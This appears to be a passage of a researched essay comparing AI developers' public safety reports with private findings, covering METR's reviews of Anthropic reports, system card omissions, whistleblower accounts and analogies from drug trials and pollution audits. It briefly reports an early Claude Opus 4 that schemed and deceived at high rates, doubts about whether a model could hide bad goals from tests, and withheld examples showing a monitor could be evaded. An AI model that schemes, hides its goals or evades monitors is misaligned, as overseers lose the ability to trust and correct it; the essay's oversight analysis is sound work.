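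Between the two reviews, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one already partly resolved in private correspondence. METR had objected, for instance, that Anthropic's argument treated reinforcement learning as the main source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training could also produce them. After the revision, METR no longer had significant issues with the claim that Anthropic's standard training was unlikely to produce such goals. In both reviews, METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

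METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This is the right choice, because a reader who saw only the later review would credit Anthropic with arguments that it made, or made properly, only after an outsider complained. The reviews also went through Anthropic, which could have vetoed them. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on what it removed.

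### The February 2026 risk report and its survey

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It used the survey in both the sabotage report and its broader risk report of February 2026 as its main evidence that the model could not automate research, but its descriptions of the result varied.

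| Where Anthropic described the survey | What it told the reader |
|---|---|
| System card for Opus 4.6 | Three people first said it was likely, and two said it was already possible |
| Sabotage report | 0 of 16 believed it |
| February risk report | None of the participants believed the model met the threshold |
| Private correspondence with METR | One of the five who first gave a worrying answer never directly answered the question |

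Five of the 16 people, or 31%, would be an uncomfortable share in a document meant to rule something out. Anthropic followed up with the five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its review of the sabotage report, METR criticised the phrase "0 of 16" as somewhat overstated but accepted that all five had changed their answers. METR learned that this was not so only while reviewing the risk report, when Anthropic told it that one person "was clearly answering something different".

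METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the published summary inaccurate. METR proposed saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. The correction concerns one person and would not have changed Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a reassuring one in the evidence it relied on most.

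METR also saw the questionnaire, which revealed larger problems. The lowest answer on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box, so the risk could have been substantial even if everyone chose that answer. Anthropic had named the survey after the threshold it wanted to test, and above the main question it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that these conversations strongly pressured anyone, but it had received only summaries of them.

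METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because by then people had used the model publicly for months without any credible report of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. As with the sabotage report, METR wrote a second review that assumed Anthropic would make the expected corrections, and told readers to prefer its original review. The inaccurate summary was still in the report on 27 April, about two months after the month in its title.

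This report had no redactions. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific cuts to it, and made no cuts to METR's review, although it could have vetoed the review. Judged by the number of redactions, this would be the cleanest of Anthropic's reports, but it plainly misstated its main evidence, which a reviewer who checked only redacted passages would have missed.

### The August 2026 risk report

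Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed the gap in safeguards mentioned in that headline, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes more of the company's lapses, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' chains of thought to grading pressure. He gives Anthropic credit for candour, provided it hasn't silently left out something worse.

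METR could partly check that proviso. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their 20 October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made the company look better on monitoring, which is important because it is supposed to catch a model that misbehaves.

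Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the example, since it could help anyone who wants to evade the monitor, possibly including a future model trained on the report. However, Anthropic could have withheld the example and still told readers that it counted against the safeguard. Readers learned that from METR two months later. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut the passage but did neither, so it didn't try to keep the unfavourable judgment secret once METR had made it.

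METR's review of 5 November allows the closest comparison of public and private wording. METR wrote it alongside its assessment of research acceleration and had a private version of the risk report. Brinsa compares the two versions' passages on whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, an early warning threshold that the company had updated since February. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

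The public sentence was true to the company's best estimate but misleading about how close the company was to the threshold, because "not yet" could mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. If the error in the 1.97 estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a figure invented here for illustration, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is about 44%. If we lower the centre to 1.85 to allow for Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high, the chance is still about 23%. A board told that there was a one in four chance of having already crossed a warning line would probably want to discuss it, but a board told only "not yet" would have no reason to.

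Confidentiality does not easily explain the difference. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's acceleration assessment, published the same day, yet it let METR discuss the private estimate. If Anthropic could safely publish the number in November, it could probably have written "close to a factor of 2" in August without helping a competitor much, although the number may have become less sensitive in between. METR concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, so for 12 weeks the public had a more reassuring impression than either the company's private text or its outside reviewer supported.

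### What system cards leave out, and when they appear

System cards are harder to check than risk reports because outsiders rarely see the internal documents behind them. The main exception is their summaries of outside evaluators' work, since some evaluators also publish their own accounts. For example, OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed METR's distrust of its own measurement but omitted the estimates in hours. The highest estimate was about 24 times the lowest, so a reader of the card would know that the measurement was unreliable but not that it was nearly useless.

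OpenAI had an argument for leaving the numbers out, because METR considered none of them robust and headlines could have irresponsibly quoted "270 hours" without that caveat. OpenAI also linked to the full report, which limits the harm from a selective summary. If OpenAI had refused to approve METR's report, nobody outside the two organisations could have noticed the omission.

Companies sometimes publish damaging results from outside evaluators. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of the model, which had schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic released a later version. METR needed Anthropic's permission to discuss Apollo's observations of the early version for its pilot review, and Anthropic gave it. If evaluators need a developer's permission to discuss each other's findings, they can't easily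 check how the developer summarizes them.

The timing of a system card can matter as much as its wording. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Customers therefore began using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 before they could read the developer's account of the tests, and they never got one for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's reason is defensible for a model that adds little to what earlier ones could do, but the developer makes that judgment itself, and without a card it does not have to show its evidence.

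A model that a company never releases may have no system card. Risk reports can cover such models because they are published on a schedule rather than at product launches. Anthropic's August report, for example, disclosed Model 2, an internal system that the company had no plans to release. But the report's coverage date was a month before publication, and a model that staff are already using can do harm inside the company in the meantime.

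Information about one model can also appear in another model's system card. Anthropic used the system card for Haiku 4.5, a later model, to explain how it had addressed training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. Readers interested in Opus 4 would have had little reason to look there.

Companies may also revise a report after publishing it. METR expected Anthropic to update the public versions of both its February 2026 reports after receiving comments. Companies should correct their mistakes, but a correction can hide the fact that a mistake was made, and an official who relied on the earlier text may not find out that it has changed. METR's paired reviews record what was wrong. Most system cards have no outside reviewer to keep such a record, so readers depend on the developer to date and describe its changes.

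### What the paired versions show, and why they are rare

METR agreed each time with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. The important differences concerned how well the evidence supported that conclusion and how close the company was to a threshold. Most of them arose outside the marked redactions, which METR generally found reasonable until the examples withheld in August. Anthropic's summary of a survey and its description of an estimate misled readers more than its five footnoted cuts in the Opus 4.6 report. The error in the SHADE-Arena result didn't favour the company, but the misreported survey, the missing examples and the phrase "not yet" all made the situation look safer than the private evidence did.

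These comparisons were possible because Anthropic chose to share the private text, answer questions for weeks and let METR publish criticism that Anthropic could have stopped. The pilot review took about ten weeks, and METR needed staff who understood the subject well enough to notice that an accurate sentence gave the wrong impression. Even then, METR depended on Anthropic to tell it what wasn't in the private text, and it took two reviews to discover one missing survey answer.

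A company has less reason to invite an outside reviewer to compare its public and private accounts if the two differ sharply. The gaps METR found are therefore a poor guide to those at other developers, which could be larger. They could also be smaller if a developer writes no long private assessment, but that would not be reassuring. OpenAI writes internal reports on capabilities and safeguards, but no outside reviewer is known to have published a comparison of one with the system card that summarises it.

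## What insiders say about altered or withheld findings

For most developers, no outsider has compared internal findings with published ones, so often only employees who saw a finding before and after it was changed can report the change. Several employees have spoken to journalists, regulators or Congress since 2020, but few described a safety evaluation. Most of their accounts concern academic papers, economic research, or studies of how social media and virtual reality affect children. These accounts are evidence of how technology companies treat unwelcome research in general, but a company might treat tests of its AI models better or worse.

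| Account | Alleged act | Best supporting evidence | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft engineer, 2024 | Deletion of a public warning | His letter to Microsoft's board | Safety of an AI product |
| US government testing exercise, 2024 | Refusal to publish | A participant's own statement | Safety of AI systems |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2024 | Too little time for tests | Unnamed sources | Safety evaluation |
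| Google's review of papers, 2020 | Softer wording | Internal messages and a draft | AI research (analogous) |
| Google and Timnit Gebru, 2020 | Demand to withdraw a paper | Both sides' statements, and the paper | AI research (analogous) |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Delay and refusal to publish | Seven unnamed scientists | AI research (mostly analogous) |
| OpenAI's economists, 2025 | Reluctance to publish | A farewell message and a memo | Economics (analogous) |
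| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | Deletion, softer wording, blocked studies | Senate testimony, and messages that two courts read | Child safety (analogous) |

### Safety tests of AI systems

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that users could get violent and disturbing images from DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft offered through Copilot Designer. Microsoft advised him to take the problem to OpenAI. When that didn't work, he posted an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn in December 2023. He later told Microsoft's board that the company's legal team, through a manager, had "demanded that I delete the post", according to ABC17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. He deleted it, and said in comments published by WHDH that he still didn't know whether Microsoft had passed the letter on to OpenAI's directors.

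Jones wrote to US regulators and Microsoft's board in March 2024 (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Associated Press). He asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, among other things, whether Microsoft had interfered with his attempt to warn OpenAI. The commission told Quartz that it had received the letter but declined to comment. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it appreciated his testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels.

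Jones's evidence about the lawyers is second-hand, but he put it in a letter to directors who could easily have checked it. Microsoft may have had a decent reason to object to the post, because publicly describing a weak safeguard can help people get around it. That would not justify keeping the letter from OpenAI's board, and it isn't clear whether Microsoft did. Jones also said ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems, so his finding reflected badly on Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

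In another case, the US government withheld findings from a red-teaming exercise it held in autumn 2024, in which participants attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. One participant writes in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group wrote a report on the vulnerabilities it found and how it exploited them, but that the report was never published. According to The Decoder, several people told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency involved, said that releasing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

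The participant's statement is good evidence that the report existed and went unpublished, but weaker evidence of the motive, since the participant only points out that this was January 2025. Changes of administration delay many documents, and the agency was apparently cautious already. If WIRED's sources are right, officials suppressed the report because they guessed their successors would dislike it. In that case, political pressure affected a government evaluation even though the evaluators didn't answer to developers. The guess may have been partly wrong, since the new administration's AI action plan, published that July, called for this kind of red-teaming. The plan also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework.

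The account closest to an ordinary evaluation before release concerns a short deadline rather than an edited text. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. Mira Murati, a senior executive who left that autumn, often had to settle arguments between researchers who put safety first and the commercial team. OpenAI has said that it did not cut corners on its safety process. A short deadline, like a narrow scope, can leave a bad result undiscovered, so that it never reaches the report.

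### Research papers at Google and OpenAI

The clearest evidence that an AI company softened its researchers' wording comes from Google. In 2020, the company began requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing "sensitive topics", including face analysis and bias in Google's own services. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) described at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about AI that recommends content on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carries more of the Reuters text, adds that the manager did not want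 them to hide from the real challenges. Google declined to comment.

The manager's message could pass for ordinary editorial advice, but the change in the paper is harder to explain that way. According to the Reuters article quoted in Hasnain's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, the draft raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization, while the final version said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. Both statements can be true of the same technology, and no one had to falsify a result, but a reader of the published paper would come away with roughly the opposite impression from a reader of the draft.

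That December, Google also lost Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says it accepted her resignation. TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* reported criticism of her departure alongside the new controls on research.

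Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, and the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Google may have had genuine objections but pressed them harder because the paper was inconvenient. The documents don't show how much each motive mattered. But Bender, Gebru and colleagues published the paper in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, so outsiders can judge whether Dean's criticisms justified withdrawing it.

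More recent complaints about Google concern delay. Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025), which republished a Financial Times article, cites seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists who said tougher vetting had made it harder to publish. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use and papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the article on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. In six months, a developer may well have replaced the model a paper describes.

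The sources' description of unfavourable papers is broad enough to cover both commercial embarrassments, such as Gemini writing worse code than a rival, and safety findings, such as Gemini being easier to trick into helping an attacker. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities, but gives the companies concerned time to fix them first. DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Protecting Gemini's reputation therefore can't have been the only motive. The scientists' accounts believably describe the policy, but without seeing a withheld paper, outsiders can't tell whether it suppressed anything important about safety.

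beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings on AI's economic effects, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025, wrote in his farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

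OpenAI says it has only widened the economics team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued in an internal memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. His memo is consistent with Cunningham's message. A company that sees research mainly as a step towards solutions will have less use for a paper that only describes a harm, and the paper's authors may experience this as censorship. But WIRED's sources did not produce a rejected paper, so readers can't tell whether the work OpenAI turned down was sound. Gizmodo notes that Cunningham now works at METR. He presumably knows what METR should ask OpenAI for, although his experience at the company could make him more suspicious of it.

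Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, had helped write the company's publication policies. When he left, he said that some constraints on publishing are reasonable in industry but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. His account is less dramatic than the others and perhaps more representative. Review can stop research without anyone ordering a deletion, by making some subjects so slow to clear that researchers leave or choose others.

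### Meta's lawyers and child-safety research

The best-documented accounts come from Meta, because lawsuits forced the company to hand over messages that would normally stay private. These accounts concern children on social media and in virtual reality, so they are only analogous to AI safety evaluations. *Hidden Harms* (2025) records a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing at which two former researchers testified.

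Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, says in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that the company tightened its controls on research in 2021, when Frances Haugen, another employee, told Congress about its research on teenagers. From then on, he says, researchers in sensitive areas needed a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports. He alleges that Meta restricted which questions they could ask, softened or erased findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed. When his team found that children in Germany were receiving demands for sex acts and nude photographs in VR, he says, Meta told him to erase the evidence.

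Sattizahn says Meta told him to present harm to VR users as a problem of the whole industry, although his data showed that it was specific to Meta. In one of his surveys, 44% of VR users reported some harm within three weeks, with 39% reporting rudeness and 14% reporting physical sexual advances. If the survey covered only Meta's users, it could not have supported a claim about other companies' users. A lawyer could fairly have asked him not to lead with the 44% figure because it consisted largely of rudeness, but Sattizahn describes a different request.

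Harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. After these studies, Sattizahn says, Meta removed the questions about emotional harm because it considered the answers too risky to have. In later reports, Meta could accurately say that it had no data on the subject, and no earlier draft would contradict this.

In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) says she led research on young people's safety in VR at Meta, where a legal counterpart told her what she could study and checked that her reports would not create "risk" if they became public. She told senators she couldn't say what percentage of children came to harm in VR because Meta would not let her find out. She also doubts that she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later.

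According to Fox News, a Meta spokesperson called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. The company said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its VR division, since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety and well-being. Neither witness had alleged that Meta stopped all such research. The company's response doesn't show how many proposals Meta refused or what its lawyers removed from the studies they approved.

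Four sets of messages from November 2022 to July 2023 provide firmer evidence, though about teenagers' mental health and social media rather than VR. The District of Columbia, which was suing Meta, wanted to use the messages, but Meta invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice. In an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research to reduce the company's liability. She ruled that the messages fell under an exception to the privilege for advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. She found only probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for belief, and did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct.

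Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports. A federal court gave it some support. In an order dated 18 May 2026 by Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026), Magistrate Judge Peter Kang considered the same four documents and upheld the privilege. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains his reasoning document by document:

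- In two documents, researchers discussed changing the proposal for a study, but "ultimately" left the language alone. Meta had produced seven versions of the study.
- The disputed messages in another did not mention altering evidence, although the record indicated that lawyers had discussed redesigning the study.
- In the last, lawyers suggested several changes to a set of slides, and the slides did change. Meta had kept the earlier versions.

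Kang reasoned that if the older versions existed and Meta handed them over, it had destroyed nothing. He ordered Meta to produce them and left the plaintiffs free to try again if the versions turned out not to exist. He also noted that he was applying a different legal standard from Williams. In July, the District's appeals court declined to overturn Williams's ruling because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta.

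The judges disagreed about whether the lawyers' advice lost its protection. Neither ruling offers much reassurance to someone who has to act on research, because an executive at the presentation sees only the new slides, even if a court can recover the old ones from an archive three years later.

Safety data appears to have been withheld from the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri. At a federal trial in August 2026, lawyers for several states revealed that in-house counsel had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before he saw it, to limit his "litigation exposure risk". He replied that it was "all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) reports that he also testified he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information. If both accounts are right, he neither asked for the cut nor knew about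 it. Lawyers have a reason to make such cuts, because an executive is harder to blame for ignoring a danger nobody showed him. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer's chief executive who approves a release, but none of the insiders from AI developers describes this happening.

These documents make Sattizahn's and Savage's accounts more plausible but don't confirm their particular claims. No court has established that Meta destroyed recordings from Germany. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the federal trial, questioned whether Sattizahn's work on VR was relevant to a case about social media, but she refused to bar his testimony outright, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which privilege doesn't protect.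 The states' case ended in a $17.1 billion settlement, according to Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal*. The settlement left such questions undecided.

### Exit agreements and the people who stay silent

An unknown number of insiders never speak publicly, sometimes because they have signed an agreement not to. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

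An agreement like this can keep a safety finding secret without mentioning safety, because a former tester who said that a system card had left out the worst result would be criticising the company. The threat can also work without being carried out, so Altman's assurance, even if accurate, is weak evidence of how many people kept quiet.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other routes fail. One reason they gave was that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while much of what worried them was legal. OpenAI responded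 that it already had channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The signatories did not allege that anyone had altered a particular finding, so the letter is evidence only of obstacles to reporting such a case.

Speaking out can also make later evidence harder to get. Savage says Meta responded to Haugen's disclosures by restricting research and told staff this was to protect them from being part of future leaks. In a 2026 letter to Meta, Senator Chuck Grassley raised allegations that the company was still retaliating against whistleblowers and asked for its response by 5 August. If Sattizahn is right that Meta destroyed notes and recordings, that would explain why some of his claims lack supporting documents. But the documents would also be missing if those claims were exaggerated, and outsiders have no good way to tell the difference.

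Insiders who do speak are more likely than their colleagues to have quarrelled with the company. Gebru and Google still disagree about whether she resigned, and Cunningham left in frustration. Having a finding suppressed is a good reason for a grievance, so a grievance doesn't make an account false. But it can affect how people interpret an ambiguous act. A researcher may see a lawyer's request to replace "caused" with "was associated with" as whitewashing even if the data supports only the weaker wording. Employees also don't always know why a manager stopped a paper.

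A company may know why a finding was altered or withheld but be unable to explain it publicly. To show that a deletion was innocent, Meta might have to reveal what its lawyers said, and a litigant that discloses part of a privileged exchange to gain an advantage can lose protection for the rest. An AI developer that withheld a paper because it described a working method of attack can't defend itself by publishing the method. A refusal to comment, like Google's in 2020, is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Companies with no better defense can use the same excuse, but a judge or trusted outsider could test it by reading the material in private.

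The number of public accounts is a poor measure of how often companies alter findings. Suppose one company altered 100 findings and each had a 1% chance of becoming public, while another altered 10 and each had a 20% chance. We would expect one public account about the first company and two about the second, although the first altered ten times as many findings. Press coverage distorts the count further, because the many articles about OpenAI's economists mostly repeat what the same four people told WIRED. Meta is probably prominent here in large part because states sued it and obtained its messages.

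## Evidence from other fields on sponsors who edit findings

The AI cases made public so far are too few, and depend too much on who chose to speak, to show how often developers alter findings or how much difference it makes. Researchers in medicine and environmental regulation have measured sponsors' influence more directly because they could check published findings against other evidence. Ethics committees had kept the original plans of some drug trials, and a US regulator held the results of other trials. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a second team could remeasure a factory's pollution.

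### Publication rights in drug trials

A drug company that sponsors a clinical trial often hires academic doctors to recruit the patients and publish the results under their own names. The trial's protocol, the plan an ethics committee approves before the trial starts, may also set out who can publish what. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials in Denmark from 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints, such as a requirement that the paper represent the sponsor's views, according to Health Care Renewal's *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). None of the published papers disclosed these limits.

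The sample included only trials that had led to a paper, so it would have missed any trial whose sponsor had used its rights to prevent publication entirely. Similarly, nobody can count METR's blocked reports from the notes in its published ones. According to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009), the team used Danish protocols because it couldn't get access to British ones, and a national drug industry body later formally accused the researchers of scientific misconduct.

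*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols of 647 trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could reject a paper or at least review it first. The researchers had planned to count the two rights separately but found the wording too ambiguous. The 86% therefore combines vetoes with rights to review, so it can't be used to estimate how common vetoes were.

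Journal readers rarely learned about either right. The researchers could read the agreements for 268 of the published trials, and 197 of the resulting papers didn't mention the agreements. Another 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of them contradicted this. METR's notes about OpenAI's approval rights are unusually open by comparison.

Neither study measured how companies used their rights, but a rough comparison is possible. Kasenda and colleagues found a published paper for 61% of the trials in which the company had a say and 72% of those without constraints. Companies blocking papers would produce such a gap. But the second group contained only 39 trials, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Most of those trials also had academic sponsors, who may be keener to publish for other reasons.

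A company could also influence a paper without using any formal right, since two-thirds of the published papers had at least one company employee as an author. Kasenda and colleagues accept that a sponsor may sometimes delay publication, for example until a patent application is complete. They don't think such reasons can justify withholding results permanently, or that a general appeal to confidentiality justifies a delay.

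### What happened to antidepressant results

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse the results, and later submit the raw data. The FDA's files therefore show what a trial found before anyone wrote it up for a journal. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

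| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 published articles would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% of the full set positive. Missing trials and favourable write-ups both contributed to the difference. If the published articles had all matched the FDA's judgments, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have been positive. By this calculation, missing trials raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and favourable write-ups raised it from 73% to 94%. Taking the two steps in the opposite order attributes more of the increase to missing trials. In either case, a rule that only required companies to publish every trial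 would have left some of the distortion in place.

The 11 favourable write-ups show how someone can reverse a finding without inventing data. Each of these trials had failed on its primary outcome, the measure the company had named in advance as the test of success. Nine articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. All 11 highlighted a positive result as if it had been the primary outcome.

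In the journals, the drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations, about a third larger than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat the placebo in the complete data, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the exaggeration the companies caused, because journal editors may also have rejected papers with dull results. They also relied on their own judgment that the 11 articles conveyed a positive outcome.

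This method would work for AI evaluations only if someone outside the developer held the original test plan and the full results. The thresholds that OpenAI withheld from METR may constrain the company's own staff, but outsiders can't use them to check whether the company later changed its definition of a dangerous result.

### Sponsorship and favourable conclusions

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51),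 though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. The evidence on harms was too limited to show a difference.

These ratios don't measure editing, since a company may also get favorable results by sponsoring trials of products it has good reason to think will work, or by comparing its drug with a weak competitor. More relevantly, the review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with their own results, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) based on six papers. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when people interpret the data, although authors may introduce it without any request from the sponsor.

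Sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. A reviewer who checked only the methods would have missed the bias. METR saw a similar problem in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had no redactions but misreported the survey it relied on most.

### The Gujarat experiment

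Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. A factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee, and the auditor sent the report to both the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they hadn't taken.

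Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made these changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
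2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen. The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

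Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the engineers check a sample of plants in the control group. For airborne particles, auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

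Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. They still weren't perfectly honest, since 39% of their particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An evaluator's good character may be a weaker safeguard than people hope, and evaluators who did badly under one set of terms wouldn't necessarily do badly under another.

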